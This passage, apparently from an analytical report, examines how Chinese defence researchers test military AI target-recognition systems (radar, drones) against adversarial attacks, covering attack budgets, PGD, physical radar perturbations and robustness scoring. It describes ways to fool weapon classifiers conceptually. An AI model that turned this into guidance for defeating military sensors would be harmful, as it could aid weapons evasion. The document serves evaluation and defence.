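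Researchers make similar complaints about particular technologies. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2020) write in *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test* that drone swarms go far beyond what traditional test and evaluation can handle. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), who have air combat in mind, write in *Generalization and Robustness Evaluation Method for Target Classification* that there is no fully developed way to evaluate the reliability of target classification. On the civilian side, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Artificial Intelligence Resilience* that evaluation schemes for AI in critical infrastructure lack realistic scenarios.

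All this makes it plausible that Chinese trials miss adversarial attacks, but doesn't prove it, because the complaints concern extreme conditions, poorly chosen indicators and swarms. To prove it, somebody would have to review actual test plans and find that none includes a search for a model's errors. Most of these plans are secret, and some may well include such a search.

Existing countermeasure trials might also cover the danger under another name, since Wang's 2019 survey of electronic warfare testing defines an operational test as one with an opponent. Units also train against deception. Defense One reports that a PLA Air Force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills in August 2023.

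However, a drill trains a crew on equipment it already has, and the result does not decide whether the equipment gets approved. Testers who choose the decoys beforehand are also not searching for the model's errors, so a developer could train the software to recognise every decoy and leave it just as vulnerable to a printed pattern.

The objection is still partly right. If the opposing force in an ordinary operational test received a copy of the software and a few weeks to look for its errors, the test would cover adversarial attacks without a new event. But the results of those attacks have to be scored separately. If a trial combines jamming, smoke and printed patterns and reports only that the drone found 70 percent of its targets, the board cannot tell whether the patterns caused most of the misses or none of them.

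### From a test to a condition

Sun and colleagues come closest to recommending a requirement. They divide the development of a recognition system into planning, data collection, training, inference and deployment. During planning, the developer estimates how accurate and how robust the system should be. After training, the developer tests the model for both, aiming to meet preset targets, before installing it.

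Sun and colleagues describe sound engineering practice rather than a rule for approving weapons. They name no authority that would set the targets or reject a model that missed them. They also describe a form of defence in which developers attack their own model, measure the damage and repair the weakness. An approval board would want someone else to run the attack, since a developer under pressure to deliver may choose one that the model can survive.

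Chen predicts that militaries will use AI widely only once it is "sufficiently stable and robust", but proposes no test for this. Chen is at least as interested in using adversarial examples against an enemy. In *AI-Assisted Security Testing Techniques for Intelligent Systems*, a review from the Academy of Military Sciences, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) call security testing an important way to find defects in deep learning systems. They write about such systems across the economy and society, and concentrate on building benchmarks and generating test cases. Formal requirements are separate from these testing methods, although the Chinese Institute of Command and Control has issued a reliability standard, *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025).

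The main objection to a pass mark is that hardening a model can make it worse at its ordinary task. Adversarial training, or training a model on attacked examples, was the most effective defence against most attacks when Sun and colleagues wrote their review. They report that it also lowers accuracy on unaltered data and takes a lot of computing time. Robust models also need more labelled training data, which is scarce in military work.

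A calculation with invented figures shows what is at stake. Suppose an ordinary model recognises 95 percent of unaltered targets and 30 percent of attacked ones, while a hardened model recognises 90 and 60 percent. If the opponent attacks a share *q* of the targets, the overall accuracy in percent is

ordinary model: 95 − 65*q*
hardened model: 90 − 30*q*.

The ordinary and hardened models perform equally well when *q*, the share of targets the opponent disguises, is one seventh. If the opponent disguises one target in 20, the ordinary model does better, scoring about 92 percent against the hardened model's 88.5 percent. If the opponent disguises one in three, the hardened model does better, scoring 80 percent against about 73 percent. A pass mark that forced every developer to harden its model would therefore reduce performance wherever attacks were rare.

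But the opponent chooses *q*, and once they find that a pattern works, they will put it on more vehicles, probably starting with the most valuable. Attacks on the hardened model may be rare because they seldom succeed.

Developers can also screen inputs for tampering instead of relying only on a hardened classifier. Wang, Zhang and Chen (2024) report in *面向雷达图像分类模型的两步式对抗样本检测技术* that their method detects at least 95.73 percent of altered radar images. A board could make the test compulsory without setting a pass mark at first. It would then know how robust a model was before buying it, and could restrict a weak one to jobs in which a person checks the result. A compulsory test without a pass mark is the easiest requirement to defend because it doesn't depend on knowing how often an enemy will attack.

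### What outside analysts found

Two American reviews of Chinese writing suggest that concern about military AI goes well beyond a few specialists in image recognition. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick searched a large Chinese database for journal articles from 2020 to 2022, read 130 relevant ones in full, and concentrated on 59 that discuss obstacles to developing and fielding military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, and defence industry engineers and researchers wrote another 16.

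Some of these experts warn that adversarial examples can deceive neural networks, but their complaints about testing are broader. They write that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible situation, that tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that China lacks standards for testing intelligent weapons. Several want common standards, and some suggest standard datasets for AI-enabled missiles or dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment. Bresnick counts weak standards and testing among the most serious obstacles the articles describe.

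The second review, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), covers a later period. For this RAND Corporation study, the team examined more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025, drawing on 16 academic journals and adding news reports and statements by senior officers. Most of the research concerned ways to make kill chains faster and more effective, and testing is not one of the study's main themes. The team also found worries about hidden backdoors, and about fake signals, maps and videos made to deceive the PLA's AI. Researchers at the PLA's Army Research Institute had developed a framework for assessing how vulnerable different PLA AI systems are.

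The selection of articles limits what either review can show. Bresnick's search terms paired AI or machine learning with words such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon", but none of the pairs included testing, so the search could easily have missed a technical paper on attacking a radar classifier. The RAND team's 16 journals do not include the Journal of Radars, which published the reviews by Sun and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues. The RAND team also could read only an abstract or summary of some articles.

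The papers are also hard to interpret. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treats recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness. That is reasonable, but an author may also recommend testing standards simply because papers on new technologies often do. A topic's absence from the open literature is just as hard to interpret, since sensitive discussions may take place in classified journals. Many of the authors do not work for the PLA, and those who do may not know what other units are doing or be free to write about it.

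Both studies acknowledge that published views may differ from practice. On faster decision-making and cooperation between machines, for instance, the RAND team found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications and no evidence of concrete use. The Army Research Institute's framework is subject to the same uncertainty, since testers may apply it to every new system or may never have used it.

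## How strong the test attack should be

The toy classifier described earlier recognised its vehicle by a margin of 1.5. If an attacker shifts all 1,000 inputs by three of the 255 grey levels, the score falls by about 1.18 and the classifier still recognises the vehicle. A shift of four levels lowers the score by about 1.57, and the classifier fails. A tester could therefore reverse the test result for the same product by changing the attack limit by one grey level.

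The attack budget limits the size of the change to the input, the number of computing steps or queries, and the attacker's knowledge of the model. It also covers whether anyone could make the change to a real object or signal. Robustness papers often give a figure such as "8/255", which specifies only the size.

### Measuring the size of a change

An attack on an image changes a list of numbers, and a norm is a rule for turning that list into one measure of size. Gao and colleagues, in their 2023 review of attacks on radar recognition, give the general formula:

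‖*η*‖ₚ = (|*η*₁|ᵖ + |*η*₂|ᵖ + … + |*η*ₙ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*),

where *η*₁ to *η*ₙ are the changes to the *n* values. With *p* = 2 (the L2 norm) this is the straight-line distance between the two inputs. As *p* grows, the biggest change dominates the sum, so the L∞ norm is simply the largest change to any one value. The L0 norm doesn't follow from the formula. It counts how many values changed.

The choice of norm matters a great deal. Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1:

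| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel shifts by 8 grey levels | 10,000 | 3.14 | 0.031 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing a single pixel is the smallest possible attack by L0, which counts altered pixels, but it can be the largest by L∞, which measures the greatest change to any pixel value. *Multi-source Remote Sensing classification attack based on sparse differential coevolution*, an older Chinese experiment, changed one pixel at the same position in an optical and a radar image. This fooled the classifiers on 61.38 percent of the optical images and 38.93 percent of the radar ones. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, the pixel could have changed by only eight grey levels, and the attack might have achieved very little.

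Radar researchers have not settled on one norm. Gao and colleagues tabulate 14 studies of attacks on two-dimensional radar images, of which seven used L2, six L∞ and four L0, with some using more than one. Another study and the more recent *SRAW-Attack* (2026) bend the image instead of adding anything to it. Norms are a poor measure of bending, because moving a bright point sideways by one pixel darkens one pixel and brightens its neighbour, both by nearly the full range, although the picture looks almost the same. A test that limits only L∞ would exclude this attack, so a board that worries about it needs a separate limit on how far points may move.

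### Grey levels and decibels

A limit of 8/255 lets an attack raise or lower each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3 percent of the range. Relative to the pixel's own brightness, the same change is larger for darker pixels, since 8 steps are 4 percent of a pixel at level 200 and 80 percent of a pixel at level 10. In radar images the background usually returns much less energy than the target, so the limit allows proportionally larger changes to the background.

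Radar engineers usually state the strength of a disturbance in decibels (dB) relative to the signal:

power ratio = 10^(dB/10)
amplitude ratio = 10^(dB/20).

Power grows with the square of amplitude, so a disturbance 20 dB below the signal has 1 percent of its power but 10 percent of its amplitude. Different authors could therefore correctly call the same disturbance a 1 percent attack or a 10 percent attack.

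Grey levels don't convert to decibels at a fixed rate, because the radar's software processes the echoes before it produces an image. If the software displays amplitude directly, eight grey levels are about 3 percent of the strongest echo's amplitude. If it instead spreads a range of 50 dB evenly over the 255 steps to keep weak echoes visible, eight levels are about 1.6 dB, which changes a point's amplitude by about 20 percent. A requirement written in grey levels therefore has to specify the processing as well.

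### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method spends the whole size allowance in one move:

*x\** = *x* + *ε* · sign(*g*),

where *g* is the gradient at the original input *x*, and *ε* is again the limit on the change. The repeated attack moves in smaller steps of size *α*, with a new gradient *g*ₖ each time:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₖ + *α* · sign(*g*ₖ)).

The clip operation pulls back any value that has moved more than *ε* from the original. With a limit of eight grey levels, fifty steps of one level each can therefore change a value by at most eight levels. The best-known version of the attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point inside the limit.

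Taking several smaller steps lets an attack correct an overshoot. For example, brightening a pixel might increase the model's error for the first three grey levels and then reduce it. With a limit of eight levels, a single-step attack brightens the pixel by all eight and overshoots. A repeated attack with steps of two levels reaches four, where the gradient has reversed, and then steps back to two, so it stays close to the value that causes the most error.

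The choice of attack can make a large difference to how robust a radar model appears. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025), led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tested five networks on images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from echoes recorded as the sensor moves. The widely used ResNet networks held up relatively well against a single-step attack, but their accuracy fell substantially further under iterative attacks. A developer could therefore raise such a network's score by choosing the weaker attack.

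Recent radar work mostly treats the repeated attack, PGD, as the standard. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) calls the single-step method fast but relatively weak, and calls PGD a standard benchmark. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on radar target recognition, defines adversarial robustness as accuracy against PGD at a specified budget.

Ma (2023) noted in *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* that repeated attacks succeed more often than single-step attacks when the attacker has full knowledge of the network, but that single-step attacks did better on a network the attacker had not seen. Repeated attacks fit too closely to the substitute model used to build them. Researchers had remedies by 2023, such as attacking several substitutes at once, so a test on an unseen network should use a repeated attack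 with one of these improvements.

Once a tester has chosen a strong multi-step attack, the choice of attack matters much less than the size of the change it makes to the input. In *SDM* (2026), a civilian paper that tests attacks on small colour photographs, PGD fooled a hardened model on 31.53 percent of images at 4/255 and on 99.43 percent at 24/255. The paper's new attack beat PGD by only about one percent. The tester still needs to check the number of steps, which is easy to do by doubling it and seeing whether accuracy falls further.

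### What the attacker knows

Of the 14 radar-image studies in Gao and colleagues' table, nine gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, three gave no knowledge of its internals, and two tried both. The review also describes a grey-box attack, in which the attacker knows the network's type and structure but not its weights. This might match what an enemy would know after reading the developer's published papers.

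Like DARPA, Gao and colleagues doubt that an attacker would have full knowledge of the model. A radar and the aircraft it is trying to identify don't exchange information, so the aircraft's crew cannot see how the model responded and adjust the attack. Attacks made without inside knowledge take too long to calculate for real-time use and usually succeed less often.

The Shanghai Jiao Tong team used only white-box attacks because, they argued, a robustness test should examine the worst case. This seems reasonable for a first test. A model that survives an attacker with every advantage will probably survive a less informed one who is allowed to make the same changes. Failing shows much less about the danger in battle, so a model that fails needs a second test against an attacker with more realistic knowledge. The testers should state how many queries that attacker may make. Gao and colleagues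 define a black-box attacker as one who can still interact with the model, and an enemy with a captured drone on a workbench can make far more queries than one who gets a single pass over the battlefield.

The strength of a test attack also depends on whether the attacker knows about any defence around the model. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that a civilian image model with an added defence still classified 68.25 percent of images correctly at 8/255, and 58.62 percent at 20/255. The attacker in these trials did not know that the defence existed, so the paper treats the figures as an upper bound and uses separate attacks designed around the defence as the stricter assessment. A weapon board that considered only the 68.25 percent figure would be assuming that the enemy does not know about the defence.

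### What the attacker can build

A camera can photograph a printed pattern, which then appears in the digital image. To change a radar image, the attacker has to alter the echoes, and the radar combines many of them to form each image. Gao and colleagues point out that changing every pixel this way is hard. The background behind a moving target also keeps changing, so they favour attacks confined to the area around the target.

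*A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by the stage of the imaging process they change. Digital attacks edit the finished image. Pseudo-physical attacks also edit the image, but only with changes that resemble real radar reflections. Physical attacks alter the target's reflection or the returning signal. A paper may therefore use physically plausible patterns without showing that anyone could produce them on a vehicle.

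*Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* gives an example of such a tighter budget. The method adds reflecting points only within the target's outline and keeps their strength within the radar's dynamic range, the span between the weakest and strongest echoes it can record. The paper then reports testing the result in a simulation of the radar signal. The attack succeeded 35.81 percent of the time on average across ten models, which is far below the near-total success of unrestricted attacks but would still be a serious problem for a weapon.

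Limits on physical attacks need as much care as numerical limits. When Ruan and colleagues tested corner reflectors, a common kind of radar reflector, adding reflectors gave an attack success rate of 12.2 percent, but adjusting the roughness of their surfaces gave 85.6 percent. A test plan that limited the number of reflectors but did not cover surface roughness could miss most of the threat.

### Budgets in defence-linked experiments

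Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), several of whom also worked on the 2021 review from the National University of Defense Technology, tested nine types of network against seven attacks in *Adversarial robustness evaluation of multiple-source remote sensing image recognition*. They used public sets of optical and radar images but had military uses in mind, including reconnaissance and the final guidance of missiles. Accuracy fell substantially in every case. The abstract doesn't say how much the attacks changed the images, so the result shows that the weakness is widespread but not how small a change exposes it.

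Shen and colleagues (the radar team, not the swarm researchers) used 6,000 measured range profiles from three types of air target. A range profile plots the strength of an aircraft's echo against distance along the radar's line of sight. They attacked a small network with the single-step method, PGD and a black-box transfer attack. Their defence combined adversarial training, a network that cleans the input and a check for anomalies afterwards. It cut the attack success rate to 9.2 percent, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 percentage points and added less than 20 percent to processing time.

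This experiment is more convincing than one on simulated echoes because it uses measured data. But the abstract gives the 9.2 percent without the size of the change, and does not mention whether the attacks accounted for the cleaning network and the anomaly check. If they targeted only the classifier, the figure is an upper bound on robustness, like those in *DRIFT*.

Su, Quan and colleagues, in *Optimal adversarial sample generation method in SAR ATR*, are more explicit about size. (ATR stands for automatic target recognition.) They used MSTAR, an American collection of radar images of military vehicles, and a second set called MiniSAR. The attacker's substitute models and the target models had separate training images. The team then looked for the point at which a detection network would notice that somebody had tampered with the image, and set the attack just there. The answer depended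 on the detection network:

| Network looking for tampering | Limit, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Limit in grey levels | Target model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 0.0310 | 7.9 | 28.81% |
| DETR | 0.0330 | 8.4 | 25.19% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0452 | 11.5 | 12.37% |

The team's preferred value, 0.031, is almost exactly 8/255.

The Shanghai Jiao Tong experiment, which is civilian but also used MSTAR, set a limit eight times smaller, at 1/255, or 0.4 percent of the range. Ordinary models already showed little resistance at that limit, while models hardened against such attacks kept 70 to 90 percent accuracy. The team then raised the limit, using 50 steps per attack, and the hardened models failed almost completely at 3/255.

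All these budgets were set for experiments. Su and colleagues offer theirs as a benchmark for research on attacks, and the Shanghai team deliberately picked a very low limit to show how little it takes to fool a model. Neither group proposes its budget for accepting weapons. A budget for that purpose also needs an argument connecting its limits to the conditions the weapon will face.

### Choosing a budget by convention

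The easiest option is to use the same attack limits as other researchers. Both *SDM* and *MAPE* (2026), a paper on defending image classifiers, test L∞ limits from 4/255 to 24/255. A shared range lets readers compare results, and a developer can't easily accuse the tester of picking a limit to make the product fail.

But convention doesn't settle which value in the range a board should use, and the choice can decide which defence wins a competition. *MAPE* compares its own defence with an earlier one called LDT. The new defence was 3.1 percent more effective on average at 4/255, but 105.9 percent more effective at 24/255. A board that tested only at 4/255 would see little difference and might reasonably buy whichever was cheaper.

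The numbers also come from work on ordinary photographs and may not suit radar. The hardened photograph model in *SDM* resisted about two thirds of attacks at 4/255, while the Shanghai team's hardened radar models had almost no resistance at 3/255. Some of this gap comes from training, since the Shanghai team hardened its models only at 1/255. Even so, testing those models at 8/255 would probably give them all scores near zero, so a buyer could not tell which was better.

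Developers can also easily train for a well-known attack size. The Shanghai results suggest that hardening may not extend far beyond the attack size used in training, so a developer who knows that the test uses 8/255 could build a model that does well at that size but fails badly at 12/255. Testing above the published limit would expose this weakness.

### Choosing a budget by invisibility

Many papers limit the attack to changes too small for a person to notice. This makes sense when a person will see the images. If an analyst reviews satellite pictures after software has sorted them, a strange bright pattern on a tank may attract attention, so a nearly invisible change is more dangerous than an obvious one.

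A missile seeker's software receives the radar data, classifies the target and steers, and nobody sees the data before the missile arrives. An attacker gains nothing by making changes to that data invisible to people, so a test that allows only invisible changes leaves out attacks the enemy could use.

Requiring changes to be invisible can also lead testers to alter the wrong part of the image. *SRAW-Attack* allows larger changes to the background than to the target because people notice them less there. Gao and colleagues would keep changes near the target because an attacker cannot control a moving target's background. Their reason is much better for a weapon that nobody supervises.

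Even when no person is watching, one reason to limit the size of the changes is that an automatic check may be in place. Gao and colleagues cite work showing that software for detecting adversarial radar images gets worse as the changes get smaller, so an attacker facing such software has good reason to keep them small. This supports the approach of Su and colleagues, who use a detection network to set the limit, although their table shows that the limit then depends on which network the defender installs. A board could use this method if the weapon actually carries the detector and responds usefully to its alarms.

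The attack's strength also needs an upper limit because the correct label must still apply after the attack, and burying a tank's echo under noise would defeat any classifier. That limit should therefore be based on how much of the target's signal survives, which engineers can estimate without judging whether the image looks normal.

Ma objects that traditional jamming adds so much interference that the attack is too obvious. A radar crew that notices jamming can change frequency or switch to another sensor, so the attacker has a reason to keep the signal weak. This applies to a crewed ground radar, but much less to a missile seeker.

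### Choosing a budget by what an enemy can do

The most defensible limits on a test attack for approving a weapon are based on an estimate of the enemy's equipment, access and time. These limits can be quite different from conventional ones.

Suppose intelligence officers judge that a transmitter on an enemy aircraft can add a disturbance 20 dB below the aircraft's strongest echo in any 10 of the 200 cells of a range profile. Gao and colleagues describe roughly this kind of attack, in which a search finds the most vulnerable cells and a jammer puts pulses into them. If the strongest echo has an amplitude of 1, the disturbance has an amplitude of 0.1. The amplitude in the strongest cell can then be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, depending on how the two waves line up.

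A conventional test at 8/255 would allow a change of 0.031 in each of the 200 cells. This is less than a third of the change the enemy can make in the 10 cells it can reach, and the test also changes the 190 cells it cannot. A model could therefore pass the test but fail against the transmitter, or fail the test but be safe from the transmitter. A stronger conventional test would not fix this, because it would still apply the same limit to every cell.

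This approach depends on an estimate that may be wrong. The board will approve a weapon the enemy can fool if the estimate is too low, and may reject a useful weapon or pay for unnecessary hardening if it is too high. Estimates also become outdated, for instance when the enemy captures a drone. A military is unlikely to publish its estimate, or even to share all of it with the developer, who then has to build to a requirement without seeing the reasons for it.

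Testing at a range of strengths reduces the damage from a bad estimate of the threat. In the example, the tester could run the attack at 30, 25, 20 and 15 dB below the strongest echo, with 5, 10 and 20 cells, and record accuracy for each combination. If the board later learns that the enemy has a better transmitter, it can look up the result instead of repeating the trial. The record would also show whether accuracy declines gradually or drops suddenly just beyond the expected threat.

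A tester could also search for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, instead of choosing a limit beforehand. When the Shanghai team tried this, the results did not always agree with accuracy under attack. Its hardened version of one network, ResNet18, could be fooled by smaller changes than some competing models, yet it classified more attacked images correctly. The smallest-change figures are therefore useful alongside tests at fixed strengths, but are a poor replacement for them.

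## Robustness scores and how they are combined with other measures

After an attack at a fixed budget, a tester knows which images the model still classified correctly and which it got wrong. The tester can turn these results into a score in several ways, and different methods can rank the same models differently. A board that also cares about range, speed and reliability then has to decide how much weight to give the score.

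*A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 30 indicators and rates each from one to four stars for how closely it relates to adversarial robustness. Li, Sun and their colleagues work at the College of Systems Engineering of the National University of Defense Technology, and two of them list test and evaluation among their research interests.

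### Counting right answers

With *N* test inputs, the three basic scores are

clean accuracy = unaltered inputs classified correctly ÷ *N*
robust accuracy = attacked inputs classified correctly ÷ *N*
attack success rate = attacked inputs that produce the intended error ÷ *N*.

If every wrong answer counts as a success for the attack, robust accuracy and attack success rate add up to 100 percent. But some researchers calculate the attack success rate using only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack reduces this to 450. The model's robust accuracy is 45 percent. The attack success rate is 55 percent if all the images are counted, or 50 percent if only the 900 are.

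The names of these scores can also mislead. Li and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" for the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong, while other authors use it for the share the model gets right. A score of 0.8 could therefore indicate either a robust model or a vulnerable one.

The review gives robust accuracy only three stars, on the grounds that it is too narrow a measure by itself. It gives clean accuracy one star because clean accuracy doesn't measure robustness at all, but still recommends reporting it in every evaluation, since a model that resists attacks but fails at its ordinary task is useless.

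One of the four-star indicators seems less useful than its rating suggests. It averages the model's confidence in the right answer, but only over the attacked images that the model classified correctly. A model that correctly classifies 1 of 100 attacked images with 99 percent confidence would outscore a model that correctly classifies 90 of them with 80 percent confidence.

### The smallest harmful change

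Another score is the smallest change that causes an error on each image:

*r*(*x*) = the smallest *D*(*x\**, *x*) for which *C*(*x\**) ≠ *y*.

For the toy classifier, this is the margin divided by the combined size of the weights, 1.5 ÷ 100 = 0.015, or about 3.8 grey levels, so it withstood a shift of three levels but failed at four.

Finding the exact distance is much harder for deep networks. Li and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in general. Researchers therefore settle for bounds. If an attack finds an error at six grey levels, the smallest harmful change is at most six levels, although a better attack might find one at four.

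A bound from the other side requires a proof. The certified radius *R*(*x*) is a distance within which the output provably cannot change:

*C*(*x\**) = *C*(*x*) for every *x\** with *D*(*x\**, *x*) ≤ *R*(*x*).

If the certified radius is two grey levels and the best attack needs six, the true limit lies between them. A tester can also report certified accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured under an actual attack.

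CROWN, one of the methods in the review, calculates such proofs for several common types of network. It took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. CLEVER, another method, samples how steeply the model's output changes near an image and estimates the bound statistically. It works on more kinds of model, but its estimates can be too high, so a board should not accept a CLEVER score as a guarantee.

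Certified results don't depend on the tester's skill at attacking, which is an advantage in a dispute with a developer, but they do depend on the norm used to measure changes to the input. A proof that no pixel change of up to two grey levels can fool a radar classifier doesn't cover an attack that moves a bright point sideways or adds a strong reflector.

### Accuracy as a curve

A tester can repeat an attack at several strengths and plot robust accuracy against the attack budget *ε*. At each *ε*, the curve shows the share of images that the model classifies correctly without an attack and that need a change larger than *ε* to be misclassified.

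To see what the curve adds, take two models tested on only five images each. The smallest harmful changes, in grey levels, are as follows, with 0 for an image the model got wrong from the start:

| | Smallest changes | Accuracy at 0 | At 3 levels | At 5 levels | Area from 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0, 1, 2, 6, 11 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Model 2 | 0, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.4 |

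The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. This number equals the average of the smallest changes, counting anything above eight as eight, and is the same for both models. Yet model 2 is twice as accurate as model 1 against an attack of three levels and fails completely at five. A board that knows the enemy can manage about three levels should prefer model 2, but it could not tell this from the area alone.

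The area also depends on the attack. Li and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues that tests 10 or 20 attack strengths, fits a smooth curve to the attack success rates and measures the area beneath it, so a smaller area is better for the defender. Of four attacks on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the single-step attack had the smallest area. Li and colleagues conclude that the network resists that attack best, but the single-step attack is also generally weak. Another method in their review is safer for approval because it runs attacks with many combinations of settings and keeps only the lowest accuracy at each strength.

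Another kind of curve plots accuracy against the number of queries. In one of the review's examples, two models fell to zero accuracy by 20,000 queries, but one fell more slowly. The slower decline could matter a great deal against an enemy who has only a few minutes with a captured drone.

### What has changed since 2022

Li and colleagues concluded that no fair and uniform indicator of adversarial robustness existed, and urged researchers to develop one. Nobody appears to have produced one that the field accepts. Researchers still use the same basic scores, but have paid more attention to the quality of the attacks used to calculate them. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, which introduces the AttackBench benchmark, warns that many tests use mismatched models, unverified attack software and unequal amounts of computing, which creates a false sense of security. Li and colleagues had already advised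 against running attacks only at their default settings.

A faulty attack makes a model look better on robust accuracy, the smallest change found by the attack, and the curves. Adding more scores doesn't help if they all come from the same attack.

Chinese researchers have also proposed judging more than resistance to attack. The 2026 review of AI resilience in critical infrastructure, by another team of Li and colleagues, divides resilience into robustness, defence, recovery and the ability to evolve. Robust accuracy doesn't measure recovery, so a drone that misclassifies a tank for one second and then corrects itself might get the same score as one that never corrects itself. The team also wants evaluations to cover several dimensions and produce reproducible results.

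### How evaluators build an index system

Chinese evaluators usually combine measurements through an index system (指标体系), a tree with the overall judgement at the top and measurable indicators at the bottom. He, Fu and Fu (2023), also at the National University of Defense Technology, explain the arithmetic in *Review of Automatic Target Recognition Evaluation Method Development*. The evaluator puts every measurement on a common scale, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

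total = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*w*ₙ,

where *a* is the score on an indicator and *w* is its weight. The weights normally add up to 1.

Setting the weights requires most of the judgement. Experts often do this with the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), comparing indicators two at a time, usually on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (one is far more important). If clean accuracy and robust accuracy are the only indicators, and an expert judges clean accuracy nine times as important, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If the expert judges it four times as important, they are 0.8 and 0.2. With three or more indicators, the comparisons may contradict each other, so the method includes a consistency check.

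Zhang, Peng and Liu (2024) follow this pattern in *Research on the Evaluation of the Combat Effectiveness*, a paper on a drone system. Their indicator tree has branches for reconnaissance, command and communications, mobility and penetration, protection, and support. They link the indicators to test events, take the weights from expert consultation and AHP, and calculate weighted sums for the branches.

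An indicator's share of the total score is its own weight multiplied by all the weights above it, so a deep tree can unintentionally make an indicator almost irrelevant. If performance carries 0.2 of the total, recognition 0.3 of performance, and adversarial robustness 0.25 of recognition, then robustness carries 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.015 of the total. Raising robust accuracy from 0.20 to 0.70 would add less than 0.01 to the total.

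Other methods take the weights partly from the data. *Effectiveness Evaluation of Intelligent UUV Target Recognition and Counter-contermeasure*, a paper on uncrewed underwater vehicles, combines subjective and objective weights and ranks the options by how close they come to an ideal result. Objective weighting often gives more weight to indicators on which the candidates differ. This is sensible for choosing between good products, but it can miss a security weakness that every candidate shares. If every candidate had a robust accuracy of 0.05, the indicator wouldn't separate them, and this kind of weighting would give it no weight, even though they were all easy to fool.

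### Where robustness sits in published systems

*Construction of Intelligent Equipment Capability Evaluation System* (Peng, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains the most directly relevant proposal. The paper lists the team's affiliations as Anhui Polytechnic University, the Naval University of Engineering and two PLA units. It divides the evaluation of intelligent equipment into six modules: safety, survival, performance, effectiveness, support and integration. It also lists a dozen traditional evaluation methods in a table, including AHP, expert scoring and simulated combat.

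Neither the abstract nor that table mentions robustness or adversarial attack, or gives any weights. An evaluator could reasonably put adversarial robustness under safety, survival or performance. The choice would affect its weight and the measures it is traded off against, which might include armour under survival or recognition range under performance.

Yang and colleagues give robustness a more prominent place in their paper on target classification for air combat. They build one model for evaluating generalisation, which is how well a classifier handles new data, and another for evaluating robustness. They consider the data, the algorithm and the platform it runs on. Their abstract does not give a weight for robustness. It also does not mention adversarial attack, so "robustness" could refer to noise, changed conditions or something else.

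For actual weights, the best published example is Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024). In *The Design of Radar Target Recognition Algorithm Evaluation System*, they describe software for testing recognition algorithms in radar equipment on the ground, aircraft, missiles and satellites. Users choose the indicators and set the weights themselves. The team's demonstration compared an algorithm under test with three that came with the software:

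| | Weight | Algorithm under test | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.2 | 80.12 | 88.48 | 91.55 | 92.62 |
| Recall | 0.3 | 50.03 | 53.71 | 60.25 | 62.82 |
| Accuracy | 0.1 | 84.26 | 77.12 | 88.56 | 87.67 |
| F1 score | 0.2 | 55.71 | 56.80 | 72.45 | 74.30 |
| Overlap | 0.2 | 60.54 | 64.08 | 72.31 | 72.18 |
| Total | | 62.71 | 65.70 | 74.19 | 75.44 |

Precision is the share of reported targets that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that the algorithm finds. The F1 score combines precision and recall, so the demonstration partly counts both twice. Overlap measures how closely the algorithm's box around a target matches the correct box.

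None of the five indicators measures robustness. If an evaluator added robust accuracy with a weight of 0.1 and reduced the other weights in proportion, YOLOv4 would overtake YOLOv5 with a robust accuracy about 11 percentage points higher. The models could easily differ by that much, but the table doesn't show whether they do. The software's "black-box" and "white-box" tests don't involve attacks either. In a black-box test, the equipment runs its own algorithm and sends back the results, while in a white-box test, the test system runs the algorithm directly.

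At least one Chinese index system covers deliberate attacks. Song, Luo and colleagues (2024), from a shipbuilding research institute, two PLA units and Zhejiang University, built it for the recognition software of uncrewed boats. Their *Robustness Test and Evaluation Method of Unmanned Vessel Intelligent Recognition Algorithm* includes ways to generate test data with rough seas, bad weather and human attacks on the algorithm. An evaluator can therefore fit adversarial attacks into the ordinary Chinese format, as long as they report the weather and attack results separately.

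### Two systems and two winners

In an invented example, System A is excellent on unaltered images but easy to fool, while System B is somewhat worse on them but much harder to fool. Which system gets the higher combined score can depend on the weight given to robustness.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Robust accuracy | 0.20 | 0.70 |
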